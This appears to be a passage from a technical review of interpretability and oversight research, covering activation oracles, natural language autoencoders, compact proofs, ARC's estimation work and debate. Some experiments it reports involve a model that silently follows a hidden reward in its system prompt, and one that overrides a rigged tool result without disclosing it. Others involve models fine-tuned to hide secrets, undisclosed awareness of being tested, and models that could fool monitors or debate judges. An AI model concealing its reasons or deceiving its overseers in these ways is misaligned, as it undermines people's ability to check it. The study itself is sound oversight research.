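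Labels with higher detection scores had higher specificity and sensitivity, so the scores are somewhat informative. But 80% specificity looks good on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts. The network has about a thousand inactive features for each active one, so 80% specificity would produce about 200 false positives for each active feature.

This is a single experiment on one layer of a small model, and Llama 3 8B is weak by current standards. A stronger interpreter with more detailed labels might do much better. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing labels from pairs of very similar features, so that each label states how its feature differs from the other. The test is also more demanding than most practical uses, because it requires identifying the right 32 features from the full list of labels at every token. A researcher studying one sentence can run the subject model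 to see which features are active. The labels then only have to describe those features, and a label may be good enough for that even if it is too vague to predict when its feature is active.

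## Models trained to put activations into words

An activation verbalizer is a language model that researchers train to describe another model's activations in words. Unlike the methods described so far, it does not rely on labelled parts to explain a behaviour. A person can pick one point in a text and read a description of the other model's state there, or ask a question about that state.

### Activation oracles

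LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations. This requires activations for which the right answer is known, so the training data comes from conversations in which an instruction determines what the assistant will do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics and the assistant agrees. The verbalizer receives activations from this conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. The reference answer is that the assistant presents logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics, and training makes that answer more probable.

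Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They found that oracles answer questions better if they first learn to reconstruct text from activations. In one version of this task, the oracle receives a single activation and has to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before it.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, follow the same recipe with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their oracle is a copy of the subject model with a limited set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt contains the question and one placeholder for each token of the subject model's response. At layer 18, the subject model's activation for each token is added to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder:

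h′ₜ = hₜ + λHₜ

Here hₜ is the oracle's activation, Hₜ is the subject model's, and λ is the strength, set to 1 in this study. The later layers then produce an answer as usual.

To test the oracles, Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and gave clues without saying it. The oracle had to name the word from the copy's activations. An exact score counted answers that contained the word, and a more lenient score, judged by Claude Sonnet, also counted close clues and associated words. The researchers also recorded the probability the oracle assigned to the secret word, which can reveal a near miss. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen3-8B, which had no secret word, named the exact word 93% of the time when the copy was giving hints.

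### Blind spots

One might expect an oracle to do even better if it trains on activations from the very model it will examine. Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. These are the averages over all five words and five kinds of prompt, for subject models trained purely on the game:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
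| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

A simple classifier that read the oracle's own activations could still identify the secret word far more often than chance. When the researchers removed what the oracle had learned in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the secret word rose again. So information about the word reached the oracle, but training had changed how the oracle turned it into an answer. The blind spot also depended on which word the oracle was trained on. On subject models with two secrets, an oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and one trained on "moon" did the reverse.

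Bersia and Gaintseva do not establish why this happens. One possible reason is that every oracle was trained on the same general questions. If a secret word leaves a trace in all the activations but never helps to answer a question, the oracle may learn to ignore it.

The study covers one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for subject models that refused to give clues. Still, an oracle trained on a suspicious model, which seems the natural choice for examining it, could miss a property that is always present in that model. If an earlier version of the model exists, an oracle trained on that version may be safer.

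The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle was asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks and made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question suggests what a plausible answer would look like, so an oracle can give one without reading it from the activation.

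### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem because nobody asks it a specific question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built NLAs for three Claude models. Each NLA consists of two language models: a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation.

The subject model processes some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. They scale h to length 1. The verbalizer is a copy of the subject model with a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The researchers insert h into this prompt in place of one special token. The verbalizer then writes a description z, which consists of four or five short passages totaling less than 500 tokens.

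The reconstructor is another copy of the subject model, cut off after the layer that h came from. It sees only the description. A learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z). Training aims to minimize the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

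FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing this average, and 1 means it is perfect. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the real activations as targets. The verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement because its output is made of words, which cannot be adjusted by small amounts. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

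The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To help prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read passages that broke off at a random point and described the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activation from the summary. This initial training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

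During the later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that starting point. In simplified form, it maximizes:

−‖h − AR(z)‖² − β × KL(current verbalizer ‖ starting verbalizer)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The verbalizer's output stays readable largely because it still resembles summaries written by Claude. But Claude wrote those summaries by guessing, from the text alone, what another model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

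An NLA might also share the oracles' blind spot. If something is present in every activation, the reconstructor can learn it as a constant, so the reconstruction doesn't improve when the verbalizer mentions it. But an NLA built from a model with a hidden goal did mention that goal in an audit, so the blind spot is not inevitable.

### Paraphrases and edited rhymes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by changing their wording and measuring how much the FVE dropped. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages and translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. If the meaning had been hidden in particular words, these changes should have destroyed it. Condensing a description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE substantially, but condensing also removes information.

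*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result with a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Having an outside model reword a description typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. However, about one reworded description in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the text showed which ones.

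Another check is whether the text has anything to do with what the subject model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the rhyme that Lindsey's team had studied, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the subject model's activation:

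Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, the poem no longer ended in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

In another experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind. The edit did not mention odd answers, so it is harder to explain the effect by saying the edit simply promoted a word. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and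 apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the input text. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Such a statement is a confabulation, meaning that it is fluent but has no basis in what the interpreter received.

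Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. Claims repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and are wary of isolated details. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training.

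In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found a less reassuring trend. An index of confabulation rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. The index also counts faults in the writing, and Anthropic's researchers had seen writing quality decline too, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to. But the share of unsupported claims, taken alone, also rose in the open models. These models are also much smaller than Claude, and the two teams used different judges.

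Lek's team examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of their claims were either contradicted by the input text or unsupported by it. Some of these claims may still be true of the subject model. For instance, a description may correctly report that the model expects a date to follow, even if a judge finds no support for this in the earlier text. Other claims are more clearly wrong. For a passage giving the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered three different names, all incorrect.

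Although they could contain many wrong details, the same descriptions were informative and made it easy to recognise which passage they came from. Using only the description, a language model answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. For activations of length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description z is:

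2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that the description could refer to. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly rules out up and down. The average of left and right is zero, just like the average of all four directions. The description has halved the possibilities without earning any reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy suggests either up or right, a description that rules out up now helps, and the verbalizer gets credit for it. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

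| Subject model | Anthropic's released NLA | Same method, repeated by Lek's team | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information, but well over half of its claims lacked support. Its reward still depends on how well the text helps to recover the activation, not on whether the text is true.

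### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a description with no invented details might fail as an explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out that activation. The text may still be wrong about what the activation does.

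Their example is a description claiming that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. The loss compares vectors and has no term for whether a claim about the state's role is correct.

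The same applies to the Dallas prompt. A reader can see from "the state where Dallas is" how the model might get from Dallas to Austin, while "the Lone Star State" only names Texas. The two descriptions would score the same if the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas from each. Lindsey's team needed an intervention to show that Texas was an intermediate step.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would be expected if the score rewards closeness to the right topic, since false claims on the topic also helped more than unrelated ones. The test also covered only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

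The experiments that edited the rhyme and the reward are harder to dismiss. If "rewarded" were only an arbitrary tag for an activation, there would be no reason for "penalized" to push the answers towards odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can shift the reconstruction in a meaningful way. But they argue that the evidence about the activation's role came from changing the model's state and observing its output, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high without it. They also point out that the added vector may act like a new instruction in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that the original state was a belief about rewards.

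This answer is convincing about the score, and another result from the rhyme experiment supports the distinction. The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey's team had located the planning. It had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because the rhyme there depends more on another layer or on several tokens. If so, the NLA's text was correct that the activation contained "rabbit", but a reader would be wrong to take this activation as the source of the rhyme.

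Researchers can check a description in these ways when it concerns ordinary behaviour. Šekrst and Geld are more concerned about cases with no independent answer, such as whether a model privately believes that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any of them mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was lower on ordinary use, and it generally fell or stayed level when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

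These results are good evidence that the activations contain information related to being tested. But a state that only registers artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would produce the same results, so the experiments don't establish that "the model believes this is a test."

Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying a conversation and describing it. He took descriptions of 40 conversations and made false versions that each changed a single claim, such as replacing trademark compliance with copyright compliance. He then used the NLA's reconstructor to turn each version into an activation and checked which was closer to the real one. The original description was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, and closer than the versions with one changed claim 60.2% of the time. Because only 35 conversations were usable, the margin of error on the second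 result runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

A false claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while an accurate light paraphrase increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Even without these changes, the reconstructor missed the real activation by about 22 degrees, so changing "trademark" to "copyright" barely changes the error.

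The 60.2% may make the reconstructor look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims by the released NLA for this subject model were contradicted or unsupported. Replacing one wrong claim with another should make no consistent difference, which would pull the result towards 50%. A fairer test would change only claims already confirmed to be true. Claims about what a model plans or intends matter most for oversight, but the test leaves them out because they cannot be checked against the conversation.

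### Reporting more than the text

An activation verbalizer is useful only if it tells readers something they could not get from the input text, and many tests do not check for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all their tests of what NLA descriptions contain.

The verbalizer can also add facts from its own training. Lek and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that found this in activation descriptions. On the Dallas prompt, for example, a verbalizer could decode "Dallas" from an activation and add "Texas" because it learned in training where Dallas is. The description would then mention the intermediate step even if the subject model had skipped it. This error is more likely to go unnoticed if the verbalizer is a copy of the subject model, because both have learned the same facts.

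Secret words are a better test because the text need not contain any hint of them. In one of Bersia and Gaintseva's conditions, the subject models wrote prescribed or uninformative text. The oracle trained on the original model still recovered the words well from the subject models that normally gave clues.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, controlled for the text more strictly. They gave the same neutral prompt to an original model and to a version trained to hide a word, then subtracted one activation from the other:

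Δ = h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)

Both models read the same tokens, so the difference between their activations must come from the fine-tuning. The researchers passed this difference to an NLA built for the original model. Across four open models, each with 20 secret words, the NLA named the secret for most of the fine-tuned versions. It often did best at positions before the user's message, where the text is standard formatting and a general instruction. Two words, "book" and to a lesser extent "song", came up for nearly every model, so they are weak evidence, but most of the others appeared mainly where they were the secret.

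This is strong evidence that a verbalizer can reveal something absent from the input, but weaker evidence that a single description will do so, because the success rates count an attempt as correct if any of four descriptions contains the word. In a stricter test with one description per activation, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the secret an average of only 9.2% of the time across all positions. Further training, with a bonus for naming secret words, raised this to 35.8% on words it had not trained on, and the rate of mentioning wrong secrets was mostly below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate of naming the secret rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

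NLAs did worse when the hidden change was a general tendency, in this case to give bad financial, medical or sports advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, reports based on NLA descriptions averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for a method that combines several simpler ways of reading the difference. The descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of the text and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The language model that wrote the reports then treated the format as the main finding and overlooked the useful information in the descriptions.

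### No list of parts

With a sparse autoencoder, a reader who doubts a feature's label can look up the feature, see which texts activate it, measure its strength and suppress it. An NLA's description is not built from features that can be inspected this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to which statement, and that the verbalizer could describe structure that is not there. A researcher can still test a word in the description, such as "Texas", by editing it.

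A description also covers only one token at one layer. It does not explain how the model computed that state or how later layers use it. A person who wants to follow a computation needs many descriptions, and these quickly add up. The researchers consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. At around 500 tokens per description, a transcript of that length would produce:

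10,000 × 500 = 5 million tokens

The descriptions for a single layer come to roughly 3.75 million words, or 250 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that language models could search, group or summarize them. The reader would then depend on a summary of descriptions that are often wrong in detail.

Checking an NLA description can require examining the parts of the model's computation, as one of the researchers' own cases shows. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that number instead of the tool's. To check this, the researchers traced an attribution graph, which contained features for numbers ending in 91 and 92.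 The graph showed that the model's answer drew on both results, but more strongly on the one it had computed itself.

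## Checking an explanation without reading all of it

A person who cannot read a whole explanation needs some other reason to rely on it. Mathematicians have faced this problem since 1976, when a proof appeared that was too long to check by hand.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it 124 years after someone first raised the question. They reduced all possible maps to a long but finite list of cases and had a computer work through them. They later acknowledged that these computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted.

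In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey this proof. Normally a mathematician can read a proof from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Part of the reason to believe this result was the successful output of a computer run, which is closer to experimental evidence. Secco and Pereira (2017) describe how the debate came to draw on Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that some of the alleged problems disappear on closer analysis.

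One early suggestion was to divide the checking among many readers, but then no single reader would have surveyed the whole proof. A better answer is a proof assistant, software that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its core is a small program that rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones by one of its fixed rules. For example, if it has already accepted "A" and "if A then B", it will accept "B". Mathematicians rewrote the four-colour proof for a proof assistant called Coq, which accepted every step.

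Someone who wants to rely on the theorem now has to examine only its statement, including the definitions, and the core program. The steps can come from any source, including a language model, because the check would reject an invented step like any other mistake. Tymoczko's objection still partly holds, because the person relies on a machine having run correctly, but other people can repeat the check on other machines. The check also gives no insight into why four colours are enough, even though it can make a person certain that they are.

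### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues applied a similar idea to neural networks. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

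The explanation of how they do it is short. The head attends more to larger numbers, with attention growing by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1. It then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, where the largest one dominates.

To turn this into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a number b from a network's weights, along with a mathematical argument that b can never exceed the true accuracy:

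b = C(weights) ≤ true accuracy

The argument holds for every network with this design, so people only have to check it once. The rest of the proof is a record of running the program C on one particular network, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that C performs. The simplest version of C runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation, but the proof is very long. The other versions use facts about the network to avoid most of this work:

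| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use how the network combines its parts | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use what the head has learned | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one adjustment | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof with 34 million operations relies on the way an attention head mixes the numbers it attends to. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four. The researchers count an input as correct only if all the simpler inputs related to it are correct, so the proven accuracy is somewhat lower than the true accuracy. The shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of a number, which makes it possible to group many small numbers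 together and check only the worst case in each group.

This focus on the worst case separates a proof from the tests in earlier sections. Arora and colleagues, for example, measured a circuit's faithfulness by setting everything outside the circuit to its average activation. A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage.

Better understanding can improve the bound without making the proof longer. Suppose one part of a network adds 0 points to the right answer when the last number is even and 10 when it is odd, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately guarantees only 0, because it treats the last number as even for the first part and odd for the second. An adjustment that avoids this mistake raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

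Bounds also tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, even among proofs of the same length. The bound can therefore be used to score an explanation, and unlike the scores for labels, it does not depend on a language model's judgement.

The main obstacle is the accumulation of small errors that nobody can explain. The head's preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several matrices, or tables of weights. Simplifying the finished product caused only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately also caused small errors, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way, and the resulting bound was worthless. To see how quickly this happens, suppose an explanation leaves out a million small effects, each of which shifts the output by e in one direction or the other:

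worst case = 1,000,000 × e

typical case, with random and independent directions = √1,000,000 × e = 1,000 × e

A network could work well with the typical shift and still have no provable accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors do not build up, in which case even a better interpreter could not provide one.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the method, and treats the method as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism by its accuracy and simplicity. The method would be much harder to apply to language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. A proof also needs a formal definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving helpful advice.

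To deal with accumulating errors, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is trying to develop such estimates.

### Explanations that nobody is meant to read

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. ARC expects a full explanation to be written in some formal language, possibly as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to estimate something about the network's behaviour, such as how often its output would be catastrophic.

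The obvious way to estimate this without an explanation is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting. Sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is:

(10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸

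Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million samples. Waiting for a catastrophe to turn up would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC conjectures that, for any network, some explanation allows an algorithm to do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be the network's output, where c is the part of the input that sets the question and x is the part that varies at random. The algorithm G receives the weights, the explanation and c. It may use about as much computation as running the network on 1/ε² inputs, and its error has to satisfy:

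average over c of [G(c) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would produce with 1/ε² inputs. Without c, the explanation could contain the answer, much as the format of some fuzzing tests reveals which excerpts are active. An explanation no larger than the network cannot contain the answers to all possible questions.

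The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. Roughly, the algorithm must never rely on unexamined inputs behaving like the examined ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but someone tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC justifies this restriction on the grounds that training has shaped the network to look good to people and may have shaped it to fool them.

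### How ARC measures an explanation

For most purposes, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges an explanation by the squared error of the estimate it produces with a given amount of computation. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny networks for testing explanations, also describes a stricter measure called surprise accounting. It counts, in bits, the surprising facts about the weights that the explanation relies on, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy afterwards. A yes-or-no fact with even odds counts as one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights.

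One network in the collection has 10 weights and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers. ARC's explanation uses 14 bits for facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in different regions of the input, and about 22 bits for two pairs of coefficients that are almost equal. These total 40 bits, which is plausibly what training needed. The researchers used these facts to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match that precision.

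ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. The larger network finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what several of its neurons do. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. They also used the idea behind these neurons to build a network by hand, with more neurons, that is right 99% of the time. But they could not use their understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Labels for these neurons might therefore score well on the tests in earlier sections even though the explanation is far from complete by ARC's standard.

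### Results for random networks

In 2025 ARC reported algorithms that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, along with partial progress on networks in which one of two layers is trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then presented an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them on any input. It starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average activations, how pairs of activations vary together, and similar statistics for larger groups.

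In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. In theory, the algorithm's advantage at high precision grows in proportion to the network's width, but greater depth makes its estimates less accurate.

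The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. With about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,700 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling 5,700 times would miss such an event about 99% of the time.

However, a random network has no learned structure to explain. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The remaining part, extending an estimate as training adds structure, is much less developed. The 2026 overview of ARC's research says that the organization does not fully understand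 any non-trivial problem of this kind.

ARC plans to build the explanation during training, because it may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, no interpreter could explain them, however capable.

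The algorithm also does not verify the explanation it receives. ARC argues that this is acceptable if the whole procedure is accurate on average over many training runs. Verification would multiply the running time by a factor as large as the number of weights in the network, which ARC does not expect to be feasible. Without verification, a person would have to trust both the method that produced the explanation and the algorithm that uses it.

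If the programme succeeds, a person will have only one number to read for each question, but someone will still have to define what counts as a catastrophe. ARC suggests that a group of AI models could investigate each output, but acknowledges that a more capable model might fool them. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organization's executive director considers it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network. The director estimates the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

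### Finding one false step among a million

Debate keeps the explanation in a form people can read, but an AI model chooses which part they read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue in front of a human judge, with one defending an answer and the other attacking it. The judge only has to recognise a mistake when the attacking model points it out, rather than find it alone.

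Suppose an explanation has 1,048,576 steps and one of them is false. If a person reads 100 random steps, the chance of finding it is:

100 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.01%

To have an even chance of finding a single false step, the person would have to read half of the explanation. Random checks are much better at measuring how common errors are. If 300 randomly chosen steps are all correct, a person can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the steps are false. But 1% of this explanation is more than 10,000 steps, and a single false one may be enough to make the conclusion wrong.

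An opponent who knows where the false step is can lead the judge there quickly. Suppose the steps form a chain in which each result follows from the one before. Both models state what the result should be at the halfway point. If they disagree, the false step is in the first half, because they started from the same input. If they agree, it is in the second half. They then divide that half in the same way:

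1,048,576 ÷ 2²⁰ = 1

After 20 halvings, only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If the opponent attacks a correct explanation, the judge will find nothing wrong with that last step, so the judge does not have to trust the opponent's accusation. The judge still needs an opponent that can find errors and has a reason to expose them, and two models with the same blind spot may both miss an error.

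Irving, Christiano and Amodei also showed that, in an idealized setting, debate lets a judge who can only do short calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class with many problems that seem far too hard for the judge alone. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, and they had not yet tested debate in ordinary language with people.

The original theory of debate assumed that the honest model could carry out an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions in which the honest model needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest model uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, this could be the difference between 50² = 2,500 steps and 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

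### When the opponent cannot find the error

The halving procedure fails if the opponent knows that a conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. Suppose a model produces an argument that a 600-digit number is prime because none of the roughly 10³⁰⁰ candidates up to its square root divides it. The number is really the product of two large primes. About 1,000 halvings would narrow the argument to a single candidate, which the judge could test with one division. An opponent who knows the divisor can easily win by choosing the half that contains it each time, but one who knows only that the number isn't prime can't tell which half to choose.

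However, fast tests can prove that the number is not prime without finding a divisor, and finding one may be practically impossible. An opponent with only the test result would have to guess at each halving, and would almost certainly lead the judge to a candidate that does not divide the number. The debate would then look the same as if the number were prime. In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but the problem is more serious when the judge cannot check the opponent's reason for doubt.

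Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it had arisen naturally in debate experiments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues take this as a sign that debates may tend towards such arguments in some settings. They propose a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to locate the error.

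In their protocol, a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the prime example, the estimator could give each range of candidates a very low probability of containing a divisor, yet give a high probability that at least one of them does. If the prover cannot locate the divisor either, it will have trouble showing that any particular estimate is wrong.

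The protocol has a condition called stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even when this condition fails. But a prover with a true claim needs a stable argument to win, and a long chain of steps is often unstable. If the estimator gives each of 1,048,576 independent steps a probability of 0.999999 instead of 1, the probability that all of them are correct is:

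0.999999¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 35%

The protocol may therefore protect people from a false explanation without being able to confirm a true one of the same length.

Debate also assumes that the judge weighs what the models present well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) challenges this assumption with debates in which the evidence, the accusation and the conclusion of each turn are fixed in advance. Only the style can vary, including how the speaker connects the facts to the conclusion. This separates the effect of presentation from the effect of evidence. A judge swayed by presentation could go wrong at any of the 20 halvings, unless the rules leave the judge nothing to decide until the last step.

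### Claims about features

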